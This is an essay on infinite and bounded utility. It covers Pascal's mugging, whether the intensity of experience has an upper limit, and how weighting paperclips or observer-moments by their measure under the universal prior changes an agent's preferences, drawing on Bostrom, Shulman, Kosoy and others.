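Comparing actions moment by moment removes everything the agent can't affect, such as bliss in worlds where nobody resembles it. But some programs simulate the agent and output an extremely intense experience only if it chooses $a$, and others do so only if it chooses $b$. As with paperclips, the differences favoring $a$ and those favoring $b$ each have an infinite sum. The comparison between two actions that were tied at $+\infty$ is therefore undefined, even if only bliss is unlimited.

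### The mugging with one beneficiary

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes a reader who contrasted two offers a mugger might make in exchange for five dollars. The mugger could create a huge number of happy copies of Alice, or a single Alice with a huge amount of utility. The reader was responding to the author's earlier idea that each additional person adds less utility, which blocks the first offer but not the second. Weighting by measure also fails to block the second offer.

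Let an ordinary happy moment have intensity 1. Suppose the five dollars would otherwise buy an ice cream, which adds 0.01 to the intensity of moments with a total measure of $10^{-60}$. Keeping the money is then worth $10^{-62}$. Suppose also that a program needs 1,000 bits to describe a world in which the mugger keeps his word and to locate the start of what he creates, and another 17 bits to specify the number 1,100.

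If he promises $2^{1100}$ happy moments spread over a crowd, those moments share the weight of programs that begin with these 1,017 bits. Their total value is at most $2^{-1017}$, or about $10^{-306}$, so the ice cream is worth far more. If he promises Alice one moment of intensity $2^{1100}$, that single moment gets all of the weight, which is still about $2^{-1017}$. Its value is $2^{1100} \times 2^{-1017} = 2^{83}$, or about $10^{25}$, so the agent hands over the money. On these figures, the offer becomes worth taking at an intensity of about $2^{810}$.

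The agent can't reply that the mugger is probably lying, because the 1,000 bits already account for how improbable his story is. The leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* doesn't help either if it counts people. Weighting by measure defeats the offer of extra happy days in Bostrom's dialogue, because the extra moments have to share the same total weight, but it doesn't defeat an offer to put more value into a single moment.

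### A ceiling on intensity

The most direct repair is to restore the bound $B$, limiting suffering as well as bliss. The bound could rest on a claim about minds or on the agent's preferences, and one basis is more secure than the other.

If the ceiling on intensity is a claim about minds, the agent has to be certain of it to guarantee a finite expectation. Suppose the agent gives a 99% probability to a ceiling and 1% to computable, unlimited bliss. One percent of an infinite total is infinite, so the expectation is still infinite. Certainty that some ceiling exists may not be enough. If the agent gives probability $2^{-k}$ to a ceiling of $2^k$ for each positive integer $k$, the expected ceiling is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game, and no longer guarantees a finite expectation.

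An agent whose preferences level off avoids this problem, even if it is unsure how intense experiences can get, because it treats everything beyond a certain intensity as equally good or equally bad. But it therefore places no value on reducing suffering, even by a large amount, if the suffering remains beyond that intensity.

A ceiling also doesn't guarantee a best option. Suppose an agent can start a blissful experience at any step $n$, with intensity $B(1 - 1/n)$. Starting one step later is always better, so no starting step is best, and an agent that never starts gets nothing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example with the same structure and excludes such cases by requiring utility to be continuous.

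### A ceiling on the size of minds

If every observer-moment can be described in at most $n$ bits, there are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ possible moments. Each has a finite intensity, so there is a maximum intensity, and the bound $B$ exists without any separate assumption about pleasure or pain.

How useful this is depends on how intensity relates to size. With a limit of $10^{15}$ bits, intensity can reach about 50 if it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of bits. If a mind can store the strength of a feeling as an ordinary binary number, intensity could reach around $2^{10^{15}}$, which is far more than the mugger needs.

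The limit also can't come from the physics of our universe, because the sum includes worlds with other laws. An agent would have to hold that nothing above a certain size counts as a mind in any world, or decide not to care about larger minds. A sharp cutoff seems hard to defend when the minds just below and just above it differ by a single bit.

A more gradual version would use a speed prior that divides a program's weight by its running time. Writing out a moment of $n$ bits takes at least $n$ steps, so a program of length $\ell$ that outputs it has a weight of at most $2^{-\ell}/n$. If the moment's intensity is no greater than $n$, the program contributes at most $2^{-\ell}$, and by the Kraft inequality the total is at most one. This allows unlimited minds and intensity, but the bound fails if intensity can grow exponentially with the length of the description, as it does when a mind stores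 the strength of a feeling as a binary number.

### Intensity as more measure

A third repair follows Bostrom's suggestion that intense moments might carry more weight. It would give every moment a value between −1 and 1 per unit of measure, and give more intense moments more measure. The extra measure can't come from multiplying the existing measures by intensity, because the new measures would have the same infinite total as before.

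One way is to divide each world's weight among its moments in proportion to their intensity. If a world of weight $2^{-\ell}$ contains one happy moment and one equally intense painful moment, each gets half the weight, and the total is zero. If the pain becomes nine times as intense, it gets nine tenths of the weight, and the total is $-0.8 \times 2^{-\ell}$. However intense the pain becomes, the total never falls below $-2^{-\ell}$. The mugger's offer to Alice also fails, because her moment can't receive more than the whole weight of her world.

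The problem is that intensity now matters only relative to other experiences. If a world contains only one painful moment, that moment gets all the weight whether the pain is mild or extreme, so easing the pain without ending it counts as no improvement. Making one person's joy more intense also reduces the weight given to another person's pain.

Another way to keep the bound is to suppose that intense experiences have more measure under the universal prior. On the thick computer, more locators point to the same experience, and perhaps a brain produces a stronger pain by running more copies of the same process. If so, the Kraft inequality applies without adjustment. But this repair depends on how minds work. If a mind registers stronger pain by storing a larger number, the larger number adds no locators, and an agent that adopts this repair has to deny that the pain is any worse.

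## Is there an upper limit to the intensity of experience?

The ceiling $B$ on intensity has to hold for every possible mind, not just human ones. It isn't enough for each mind to have its own ceiling. If a mind of $n$ bits could reach an intensity of $n$ but no higher, every mind would have a most intense experience, but no single $B$ would cover them all.

### Evidence from humans and other animals

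Possible rewards have no obvious limit, but a neuron can fire only so fast. In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) studied how neurons that respond to reward encode its size despite this limit, using two macaque monkeys. A monkey saw one of three pictures, each signalling an even chance of nothing or a particular amount of juice: 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 millilitres. When juice arrived, the 57 neurons recorded in one monkey responded almost equally to all three amounts, although the largest was ten times the smallest.

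The neurons had not reached their maximum, since they fired more for larger amounts of juice when no picture predicted it. In the second monkey, the same 0.15 millilitres raised the activity of the 53 recorded neurons if the alternative was 0.05 millilitres and lowered it if the alternative was 0.5. The response therefore depends on what the animal expects and rescales to fit the range of possible rewards. *Adaptive coding of reward in schizophrenia* describes similar rescaling in people, whose brain responses rise more steeply with reward when that range is narrow. But *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* found a pattern consistent with rescaling in only about 15% of neurons in a reward-related area of the rat's brain.

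These experiments provide little evidence about how good a reward can feel. Dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, which helps with learning but isn't the same as pleasure. Even if each neuron's signal is limited, a brain can use more neurons. *Deficits in context-dependent adaptive coding of reward in schizophrenia* notes that recruiting extra neurons for larger rewards would help only somewhat, since each neuron would still resolve small differences poorly. That would limit precision, but the total signal could still grow with the number of neurons.

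In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2005) build limits on feeling into a model of a forager who gathers an amount of fruit $y$ and feels happiness $V(y)$. They assume that $V$ lies between 0 and 1, and that the forager can't tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some threshold. Under these assumptions, the function $V$ that would lead the forager to gather the most fruit is a step function, with no happiness below a certain amount of fruit and full happiness above it.

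For example, suppose one tree yields 10 fruits on average and another yields 9, and both yields are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. If happiness rises linearly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 fruits, the trees differ in expected happiness by only 0.05. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 9.5 fruits, the better tree gives happiness with probability 0.6 and the worse one with probability 0.4, so expected happiness differs by 0.2. A forager who can't perceive differences below 0.1 will reliably choose the better tree only in the second case.

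The best place for the step depends on what the forager can achieve, so it should move as opportunities change. Rayo and Becker use this to explain why people get used to success and compare themselves with their peers. It also explains why more of a good thing soon stops feeling better, even for someone far from the strongest pleasure a human can feel.

The model assumes these limits rather than deriving them. Rayo and Becker point out that a forager with a wider range of feeling would choose better, but a body would presumably need extra energy to produce more extreme emotions. In an earlier draft, they also allowed that the limits might represent the physical strain of extreme states. Energy needs and strain explain why humans don't have a wider range, but they are much weaker constraints than a fixed upper limit, because a designer with energy to spare could build a mind with a wider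 range.

### Ratings of the best and worst experiences

Questionnaires usually ask people to rate pain or pleasure from 0 to 10. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) proposes that human feelings cover a much wider range, with the most intense at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In a pilot survey, 97 people recalled their most and second most intense pains and pleasures, rated each from 0 to 10, and then said how many times as intense the first was as the second. The median answer was 2 for both pain and pleasure, and seven such steps would cover a factor of 128.

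That extrapolation is shaky because the gap between someone's two most extreme memories may be much larger than the gaps lower down. The comparison with the ratings is more informative. Between 86% and 88% of respondents gave a larger ratio in words than their ratings implied, partly because someone who has rated their second worst pain 8 can't use the scale to express a ratio above 10/8, or 1.25. The paper suggests that people use the scale fairly evenly up to about 8 and squeeze everything more extreme into the top.

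The survey was small, and it relied on people's memories and on their ability to put feelings into numbers. In its simulations, a lognormal distribution of intensity, which has a long upper tail, fit the answers better than a normal one. A lognormal distribution has no maximum, but the survey could not have detected a cutoff just above the worst pain anyone in the sample remembered. Even if the hypothesis is right, it implies a wider range of human experience, not an unlimited one.

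One objection the paper considers is that intense sensations use energy, so natural selection should have made them only just strong enough to drive action. The paper replies that many causes of pain or pleasure may occasionally coincide, and that registering them all together takes a far larger capacity than everyday life requires. Both arguments concern how wide the human range of intensity is, and a finite energy supply limits that range either way.

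### What does "twice as intense" mean?

A scale that stops at 10 doesn't show that the feeling stops there. Suppose someone whose pain has intensity $x$ reports

$$r = \frac{10x}{1+x}.$$

Intensities of 1, 9, 99 and 999 produce reports of 5, 9, 9.9 and 9.99. The reports never reach 10, however large $x$ gets. The inverse formula turns a bounded quantity into an unbounded one. If we know only which of two feelings is stronger, we can describe the same feelings on either a bounded or an unbounded scale. So asking whether intensity has a ceiling makes sense only if ratios of intensity are meaningful.

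Some people who build pain scales say that their numbers stand for ratios. On the KIP scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is supposed to be ten times as intense as a 5, so each point multiplies the intensity by about 1.6. Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings on a four-point scale, gave a honey bee 2, a harvester ant 3 and a bullet ant 4. He said that one sting at each level equaled ten at the level below, which makes one bullet ant sting equal to a hundred honey bee stings. His rule compares one sting with many, so someone could accept it as a fair exchange without believing that a bullet ant sting feels a hundred times as strong as a honey bee sting.

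Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, argues that pleasure and pain scales logarithmically compress a much wider range of feeling. He starts from Weber's law, under which the smallest change people notice in a stimulus is a fixed percentage of it. Someone who can't tell 100 grams from 105 can't tell 200 from 210 either. He considers two explanations. The senses may compress the stimulus before people experience it, so that each noticeable step adds the same amount of feeling. Or experience may keep the full range, while people detect only percentage changes in it.

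The two explanations differ greatly in how intense they imply strong stimuli feel. If each noticeable step is a 5% increase in the stimulus and experience is compressed, a stimulus 200 steps above the threshold feels twice as strong as one 100 steps above it. If experience keeps the full range, it feels about 131 times as strong. People would notice the same differences in both cases, so tests of what they notice can't show which explanation is right.

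Gómez-Emilsson prefers the wider range for pleasure and pain, partly because bursts of brain activity vary greatly in size and a few large bursts account for much of the total. But this evidence doesn't show how strongly a burst of a given size feels, and no burst can involve more neurons than the brain has.

The 2023 paper proposes a thought experiment to show that the width of a person's range of feeling is a real fact about experience. An experimenter adds pain in tiny amounts and counts one step each time the person notices a change, until the person loses consciousness or stops noticing. Someone with a wider range should report more steps. The count does measure something, but it gives ratios only if every step adds the same amount of pain, which Gómez-Emilsson denied in 2019.

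Trade-offs offer another way to define ratios of intensity. If a person is indifferent between one minute of one pain and ten minutes of another, the first could count as ten times as intense. This assumes that every minute of a pain counts equally, although later minutes may be worse because of dread or milder because of habituation. It can also produce implausibly large ratios. A character in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, whom Gómez-Emilsson quotes, says that one would gladly give ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss before an epileptic fit. If the bliss lasts five seconds and the ten years would have been ordinary and pleasant, the bliss is by this method about 60 million times as intense as those years.

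It is also unclear whether a feeling's duration should be measured in clock time or in time as the subject experiences it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists this as an open problem. Gómez-Emilsson reports that people who took a strong psychedelic described their experience as at least a hundred times as intense as normal, and he suggests that such states fit more felt time and space into each moment. If so, part of what they describe as greater intensity may be greater duration. He acknowledges many reasons to be sceptical of the reports.

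Intensity can be defined by trade-offs with risk, which don't depend on duration. One pain is ten times as intense as another if a one-in-ten chance of it is as bad as the other for certain. For a sum over observer-moments, measure takes the place of probability, so one moment is ten times as intense as another if the agent would trade the other for a tenth as much measure of it. On this definition, intensity has no upper limit if, for every number $N$, there is some experience that the agent would accept at $1/N$ of the measure in place of an ordinary happy moment. Brain recordings and pain ratings can't settle by themselves whether there is a limit, because the answer depends partly on what the agent values.

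### Minds of a fixed size

A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons. If each either fires or doesn't in any given millisecond, one second of activity consists of $10^{14}$ yes-or-no events, which can form at most $2^{10^{14}}$ patterns. If the pattern determines the experience, one of these finitely many patterns has the highest intensity, as with descriptions of limited length. The same holds for a digital mind with a fixed amount of memory.

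The argument needs a small addition if the brain uses quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages. The brain then has infinitely many possible states, and intensity might rise without limit as a voltage approached some critical value. This can't happen if each quantity stays within a fixed range that includes its endpoints, and nearly identical states always feel nearly the same. In a real brain, random noise also blurs the differences between very similar states.

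So humans and all other minds of limited size almost certainly have a ceiling, whatever the survey results. But the argument doesn't establish how high the ceiling is or how it changes as minds get larger. It could be the same for minds of every size, or it could keep rising.

### Minds of every size

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described utility monsters, beings that gain far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require that everyone else sacrifice everything for them, which Nozick meant as an objection to the theory. The objection doesn't require unlimited intensity. A monster whose upper limit was a trillion times the human one could still outweigh everyone on Earth.

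Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could come close to Nozick's utility monsters. They also report that the philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than that of the best-off humans. Parfit thought that a huge population could produce a similar result, since we can always imagine more people. But difficulty imagining a feeling is weak evidence that it is impossible. Gómez-Emilsson compares describing extreme bliss to someone who feels no pleasure with describing colours to someone who has never seen any.

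Most of Shulman and Bostrom's reasons for expecting superhuman welfare don't depend on stronger feelings. Digital minds could be cheap to copy and run, and could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that the paper confuses one mind having enormous welfare with many minds having enormous total welfare. The difference matters here because extra minds and extra years must share a limited measure, whereas extra intensity doesn't.

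Two of their reasons do concern feeling. One is that designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that weaken human pleasures, which would let a mind spend more time near the top of its range. The other, which they call more speculative, is that designers could extend the range itself to levels of bliss that no human brain can produce. Neither reason implies that the range could be extended without limit.

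*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends a universal upper limit by introspection. Its author tries to imagine a perfect world, including one with a single, extremely happy person, and finds that each improvement adds less than the one before, as if approaching an optimum. A commenter wondered whether this sense of an optimum just reflects the hedonic treadmill, the human tendency to get used to good things. Rayo and Becker's model supports that suspicion, because creatures with a movable reference point would feel returns diminish at any level of happiness. They couldn't infer from that feeling how much happier other minds could be.

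Shulman and Bostrom give a better argument in a footnote. A feeling that takes over a mind's whole attention and overrides every other concern might be as intense as a feeling can be. If intensity means the share of a mind that a feeling occupies, it can't exceed 100%. An insect, a human and a computer the size of a planet would then all have the same ceiling, which is the kind of $B$ that the bound requires.

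Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this settles the question. They find it plausible that a larger, "more conscious" mind could hold a greater amount of maximally intense experience. The share account also has the awkward consequence that an insect would suffer as intensely as a person under torture if pain could completely take over its simple mind. One can reply that the person has more consciousness for the pain to fill, but that reply brings back a quantity that grows with the size of the mind.

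A universal ceiling could also come from how preferences are compared. As Shulman and Bostrom note, an agent's choices fix its utilities only relative to one another, so comparing two agents requires a common scale. Some proposals choose the scale so that every agent has an equal say. The simplest version assigns 1 to each agent's best outcome and 0 to its worst, so no mind can exceed 1, however large it is. This ceiling comes from a convention about fairness and is not evidence about how minds feel. Shulman and Bostrom object that a thermostat, if it counts as having preferences, would get as much weight as a person.

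### More experience or stronger experience?

Perhaps extra hardware gives a mind more experience without making the experience stronger. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) works out what "more" could mean. He first argues that two identical brains in the same painful state contain two pains. Otherwise, torturing someone would add no pain to the world if an exact copy of the victim's pain existed elsewhere, and in an infinite universe such a copy almost certainly exists.

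He then imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind on unreliable parts. Each logic gate gives the right output with 99% probability, and during one run every gate happens to give the right output every time. If the gates were perfectly reliable, the run would produce a full experience. If their outputs were random, he thinks it would produce none, even if every output happened to be right. Between these extremes there is no natural point where the experience would suddenly appear. Bostrom suggests that experience comes in fractions, so a run might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind.

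When the quantity of a pain falls from 1 to 0.3, the subject can't feel the difference, but there is less pain, just as there is less when one person has it instead of two. Bostrom warns that calling this quantity "intensity" would be misleading, because an intense pain feels different from a mild one. The quantity is more like measure, such as the extra measure that a thicker computer might have.

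Whether an agent's utility stays bounded depends on how it counts the experience in a large mind. Suppose a mind a million times the size of ours is completely filled with bliss. The agent could count this as a million moments of ordinary maximal bliss, which would share one program's weight and keep utility bounded, as with the mugger's offer to a crowd. It could also count it as one moment a million times as intense, which could get all of that weight, as with the offer to Alice, and utility might then be unbounded.

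Bostrom's own test for separate experiences makes it hard to treat the large mind as a million moments. He imagines a computer made of copper wires, with every wire split lengthwise. As long as the halves touch, there is one computer, because current blocked in one half would flow around the blockage through the other. A second experience appears only when insulation makes the halves independent. The parts of a large, unified mind are not independent in this way, so the test suggests that it has one experience. That experience could still be no more intense than ours, but a defender of the ceiling needs a separate argument for this, which the share account would provide if one accepts it.

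No evidence rules out a universal upper limit to the intensity of experience, but none comes close to establishing one. An agent that is fairly confident but not certain that there is a limit can still have infinite expected utility. The claim that extra hardware never makes a feeling stronger is mainly about how to define strength.

### Suffering

Suffering and bliss may have different upper limits. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating affects its reproductive success nearly as much per second. Natural selection may therefore have produced pains stronger than any pleasure. Hunger, libido and boredom also limit pleasures.

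The pilot survey found no sign of this asymmetry, since the median ratio was 2 for both pain and pleasure. But it compared each person's worst pain only with other pains, and according to the paper, a larger sample would be needed to look for differences. Even if human pain is stronger, that would only mean that the human limit on suffering lies further from zero. Shulman and Bostrom expect that designed minds could feel pleasure as intense as the worst torment, and say that misery far outside human experience might also be possible.

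*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* finds that imagined dystopias level off in the same way as utopias, but the commenter who raised the hedonic treadmill thought that utility might be unlimited particularly in the negative direction. Another reason imagination is a poor guide here is that few people have felt anything near the worst pain a human can feel.

The share account would limit suffering and bliss equally, but it fits less well with how people describe pain. On the survey's pain scale, level 8 was pain so intense that it is hard to think of anything else, and there were two higher levels. If a pain that fills nearly all of someone's attention can still get much worse, its intensity must involve more than the share of the mind it occupies.

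## What changes if paperclips are weighted by measure instead of counted?

Each paperclip counts for exactly one, so intensity isn't a problem for a paperclip maximiser, but its expected paperclip count still diverges. The remedy suggested in the 2013 exchange was to add up the measure of paperclips instead of counting them. This total always exists, but using it means the agent's preferences are no longer quite the same.

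### The measure objective

Let a program $w$ generate a world, and let a second program $q$, the locator, pick out something in that world. Both programs are self-delimiting. The measure of paperclips within the world is

$$m(w) = \sum_{q \text{ points to a paperclip in } w} 2^{-\text{length}(q)}.$$

The measure objective adds this up over all worlds and weights each world by its own program:

$$U = \sum_w 2^{-\text{length}(w)}\, m(w).$$

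By the Kraft inequality, the weights of all possible locators for one world total at most one. Only some of those locators point to paperclips, so $m(w)$ lies between 0 and 1. The weights of the world programs also total at most one, so $U$ lies between 0 and 1 as well. No term is negative, so the order of addition doesn't matter. Because $m(w)$ and $U$ are bounded, both have expectations whatever the agent believes.

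If the agent thinks that all the worlds exist, $U$ is its utility. If it thinks that only one of them exists, the weights on worlds are its prior probabilities, its utility in world $w$ is $m(w)$, and $U$ is its expected utility before it sees any evidence. It shouldn't multiply by a world's weight once to get a utility and again to get an expectation. That would penalise complexity twice, and a world whose program is ten bits longer would count for about a millionth as much instead of about a thousandth.

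### Inside one world and between two

Suppose a world has $2^{40}$ cells, about a trillion. Each can hold one paperclip, and the only locators are 40-bit addresses, one for each cell. Then $N$ paperclips have a measure of $N/2^{40}$, and doubling their number doubles the value.

Within this world, measure is the count multiplied by a positive constant, so an agent certain it lived here would act exactly like a paperclip counter. For example, it would prefer a 50% chance of three billion paperclips to a guaranteed one billion.

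The two objectives disagree when worlds differ in size. Compare two worlds whose programs are equally long:

| | Small world | Large world |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | $2^{40}$ | $2^{80}$ |
| Paperclips | $2^{40}$ | $2^{50}$ |
| Measure within the world | 1 | $2^{-30}$ |

The large world has 1,024 times as many paperclips, but they fill only about one in a billion of its cells. The large world is better by count, but the small world is about a billion times better by measure. Under the measure objective, 1,024 paperclips in the small world would be worth as much as all $2^{50}$ in the large one. A world consisting of only a single paperclip would also have a measure of 1, so if its program were as long as the small world's, the agent would consider it as good as the small world's trillion paperclips.

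These preferences affect what the agent does when it doesn't know how large its world is. Suppose it gives the small and large sizes a probability of one half each. One act would make a million paperclips if the world is small and none if it is large, and another would make a trillion if the world is large and none if it is small. The second act is better by a factor of a million if the agent counts paperclips, but the first is better by a factor of about 1.1 million if it weights them by measure. An agent that weights by measure can therefore accept the astronomers' evidence for a large universe and still base most of its decisions on what would happen in a small one.

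Yudkowsky's version of the leverage penalty divides a world's weight among its causal nodes. It leads to the same trade-offs as weighting paperclips by measure if each cell is one node and each world contains the agent once. In both cases, the agent multiplies a world's weight by its number of paperclips and divides by its number of cells. Under the leverage penalty, the division lowers the agent's probability of being in the large world, while under the measure objective it lowers the value of each paperclip there and doesn't change the probabilities.

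Suppose a mugger asks for one paperclip and promises 3↑↑↑3 in return, a power tower of trillions of threes. The agent believes that its universe has about $10^{80}$ cells, so its paperclip is worth $10^{-80}$. The promised paperclips need a world with room for them, and their total measure in that world is at most 1, however many there are. If the agent gives the mugger's story a probability of $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, the offer is worth at most about $10^{-301}$, which is less than $10^{-80}$, so the agent keeps its paperclip.

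A paperclip counter would hand it over. A mugger could still succeed against the measure objective if the probability of his story were well above $10^{-80}$ and he promised to fill most of a world, but he would gain nothing by naming a larger number.

### An endless line of cells

Infinitely many cells can't all have the same positive weight if the total is to stay finite. Suppose the cells form an endless line, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A self-delimiting locator for cell $n$ takes about $\log n + 2\log\log n$ bits, so the cell has a weight of about

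$$\frac{1}{n\,(\log n)^2}.$$

In the Elias delta code, a standard code of this kind, the weights add up to exactly 1:

| Cells | Combined weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 to 7 | 1/4 |
| 8 to 127 | 1/8 |
| 128 to 32,767 | 1/16 |
| 32,768 to about 2.1 billion | 1/32 |
| all later cells | 1/32 |

The cells beyond cell $N$ have a combined weight of about $1/\log N$, which shrinks very slowly as $N$ grows. The cells beyond cell 10,000 have 7.6% of the total weight, and those beyond cell $10^{80}$ still have about 0.4%. If each cell instead had 1% less weight than the one before, the cells beyond cell 10,000 would have only about $2 \times 10^{-44}$ of the total.

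Infinitely many paperclips now have a finite value. A paperclip in every cell gives a measure of 1, one in each odd-numbered cell alone gives 3/4, and one in each even-numbered cell alone gives 1/4. The count is infinite in all three cases, so the count objective can't rank them. Measure does rank them, but the gap between odd and even comes entirely from cell 1, because the two patterns split the weight of the other cells equally.

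In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith considers the same weighting for people, calling it "simplicity-weighted utilitarianism". He imagines people in an endless row of rooms numbered in binary and gives each room whose number has $d$ digits the weight $2^{-(d+1)}$. He takes these weights to add up to one, but the rooms with $d$-digit numbers have a combined weight of 1/4 for every $d$, so the total is infinite. Weights based on a self-delimiting code, such as Elias's, would have a finite total.

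His objections still apply after the correction. He complains that a happy person in the first room would make up for endless suffering further down the row. Under the Elias weights, cell 1 has as much weight as all the other cells combined, so a paperclip maximiser would be indifferent between one paperclip in cell 1 and a paperclip in every other cell.

Carlsmith also objects that this view implies giving up a great deal to rearrange people, even when only four people exist. Similarly, moving four paperclips from cells 100–103 to cells 1–4 multiplies their measure by 336 without making any new ones. A mugger who knew this would offer to move paperclips to cells with higher measure instead of promising large numbers of them. To an agent with one paperclip in cell 1,000,000, moving it to cell 1 is worth as much as making about 134 million more near its current cell.

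It's also unclear which cell should be cell 1. A line that runs in both directions has no first cell, and neither does ordinary space. A program that generates such a world has to start its output somewhere, and the agent will value that spot far more than the rest, even if nothing physical distinguishes it.

Among theories for infinite worlds, Carlsmith tentatively favours expansionism, which compares two worlds by their totals inside a region that grows without end. Expansionism gives every paperclip the same weight and ranks a paperclip in every cell above a paperclip in every second cell. Its rankings still depend on spacing, so it implies that moving an infinite line of happy planets an inch closer together is worth any finite amount of suffering. It also can't compare two worlds whose spaces can't be matched up point by point. The measure objective can compare any two worlds, but only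 because it doesn't weight paperclips equally.

### Kosoy's glider maximiser

Locators can also enter an agent's values without anyone putting them there. In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015), AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asks how a utility function could apply to every possible universe. Kosoy represents a universe as an infinite string of bits, weights the strings by the universal prior, and assumes that utility is bounded so that expectations converge.

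Her example is an agent that lives in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. It wants gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. In its home universe, its utility is the number of gliders at each time step $t$ within the region it can influence, multiplied by a discount $\beta^t$ with $\beta < 1$. To extend this to other universes, Kosoy decodes every string of bits as a possible history of the grid, whether or not it follows the rules. The agent gains utility from gliders among the cells that follow the rules, and loses some for each cell that doesn't.

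The agent is very patient, even though the discount $\beta^t$ looks steep. If one program outputs the whole history of a universe, another can output the same history without the first $n$ steps. The second program is only about $K(n)$ bits longer, where $K(n)$ is the complexity of the number $n$. Its output starts at what was step $n$, so that step isn't discounted. Step $n$ therefore gets a weight of around $2^{-K(n)}$ or more, however small $\beta$ is. Kosoy thinks the resulting discount falls more slowly than any computable function with a finite total. This fits with the fact that the universal prior dominates every computable distribution.

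Dai had earlier suggested weighting each part of a universe, with less weight for parts that take more bits to specify. Kosoy replied that this requires no separate rule, because a part of a universe can itself count as a universe.

Yudkowsky had found it suspicious that later events should have less reality just because they take more information to locate. Kosoy answered that without some penalty on faraway places, Boltzmann brains would dominate the agent's utility. Dai agreed that there had to be a penalty but asked why it should be this one. In a universe that lasts forever, the moment 3↑↑↑3 seconds after the beginning has a very short description, while a typical moment of similar size has an immensely long one. He saw no reason to care far more about the first. He suggested that the universal prior may only limit how much a being of finite complexity can care about different places,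 not determine how much it should.

In support, Kosoy suggested that if reality were a universal machine running on random bits, stretches of history that are easy to describe would appear more often at the start of its output. Dai wondered why only the output should matter. To output the history from 3↑↑↑3 seconds onward, the machine first has to compute everything before that. If those computations counted too, they would greatly dilute the importance of the stretch that is easy to describe.

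This question matters for paperclips because a program may produce vast numbers of them on the way to the one that its locator picks out. The measure objective gives the rest no weight unless other locators point to them. That follows from the definition, and Kosoy's picture gives no independent reason for it.

### What must a locator point to?

A 40-bit address specifies one cell, but a real paperclip may fill many cells. If a locator succeeds whenever it points to part of a paperclip, a paperclip that fills a thousand cells has a thousand times the measure of one that fills a single cell. The agent would then want as much paperclip material as possible, and one paperclip the size of a galaxy would satisfy it as well as a galaxy full of small ones. The thick computer gained extra weight in the same way. If the cells are also divided by time, a paperclip that lasts a million steps counts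 a million times as much as one that lasts a single step.

An agent that counts paperclips doesn't care how big they are or how long they last. To match it, the rule could accept only one address for each paperclip, such as the cell that contains the middle of the wire at the moment the paperclip is finished. An agent short of metal would then make the smallest paperclips that qualify, as a counting agent would.

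But locators under the universal prior can be any programs, not just addresses. Some of them describe what they are looking for, as in "the third paperclip". Suppose a test for paperclips takes 60 bits, and the locator continues with a number $k$ in the Elias code to ask for the $k$th one. In the world with $2^{80}$ cells, a lone paperclip gets a weight of $2^{-61}$ from the locator "the first paperclip", about half a million times the weight of its address. If the agent makes 999 more, all thousand together get about $0.9 \times 2^{-60}$ from locators of this kind, and their addresses add only a tenth of a percent to that. (An extra bit would have to state which kind of locator follows, but it would halve all these weights alike.)

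A thousand times as many paperclips therefore have less than twice the measure. After making its first paperclip in this world, an agent would have little reason to make more unless it could make around a million. A real test for paperclips would need many more than 60 bits, but addresses in a real universe would also need many more than 80. So doubling the count doubles the value only if descriptions are restricted to addresses, and the universal prior doesn't impose that restriction. Without it, the agent might also build one record-breaking paperclip, since "the largest paperclip" is a short description too, and Matolcsi's civilisations built obelisks for the same reason.

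It is also hard to define a paperclip in a world with unfamiliar physics. One reader asked Kosoy how her function could find gliders in an arbitrary universe, and whether it would recognise a Game of Life running on his computer. She replied that it would, because a short program can extract the state of the game from a description of our universe. She expects that an agent built the same way but with human values would care about emulated brains as well as biological humans.

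This permissiveness is a problem for paperclips, because a short program can also turn a design file on a disk into the shape of a paperclip. If such files count, the agent can raise the measure of paperclips most easily by filling every disk with copies of the file. Its utility would still be bounded, but anyone who wanted bent pieces of wire would not get them. If the files don't count, the agent needs a test for physical paperclips that works under any laws of physics. The count objective needs such a test too, but the details matter more with measure, since every extra bit in the decoding halves a paperclip's weight.

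With a long enough decoder, a locator can find a paperclip in anything. Kosoy notes a slight resemblance to dust theory, the novelist Greg Egan's idea that a mind could exist in scattered specks of dust, given a suitable way of reading them. In the extreme case, the locator ignores the world and prints a paperclip from its own instructions. If those instructions take 500 bits, every world has a paperclip measure of at least $2^{-500}$, even a world with no paperclips. In a world with $2^{600}$ cells, $2^{100}$ real paperclips would get the same measure from their addresses. The agent can't change this minimum, so it cancels when the agent compares its options. Still, a sensible definition would require the locator to copy its output from the world.

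The choice of decoder also affects the agent's values in less extreme cases. Kosoy's defence is that switching decoders changes the weights by a bounded factor, roughly $2^K$, where $K$ is the complexity of translating between them. A reader replied that $2^K$ is a large factor for values, since evidence can't correct them. Kosoy compared the problem to choosing a universal machine.

### Is it still the same goal?

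Anyone who already weights observers by measure has some reason to weight paperclips the same way, since the same programs generate both. The agent also seems to lose little by switching from counting to measure. If it knows the size of its world and addresses are the only locators, it acts as it would if it counted paperclips. If it considers every computable hypothesis, counting gives all its options an infinite expectation and so cannot rank them.

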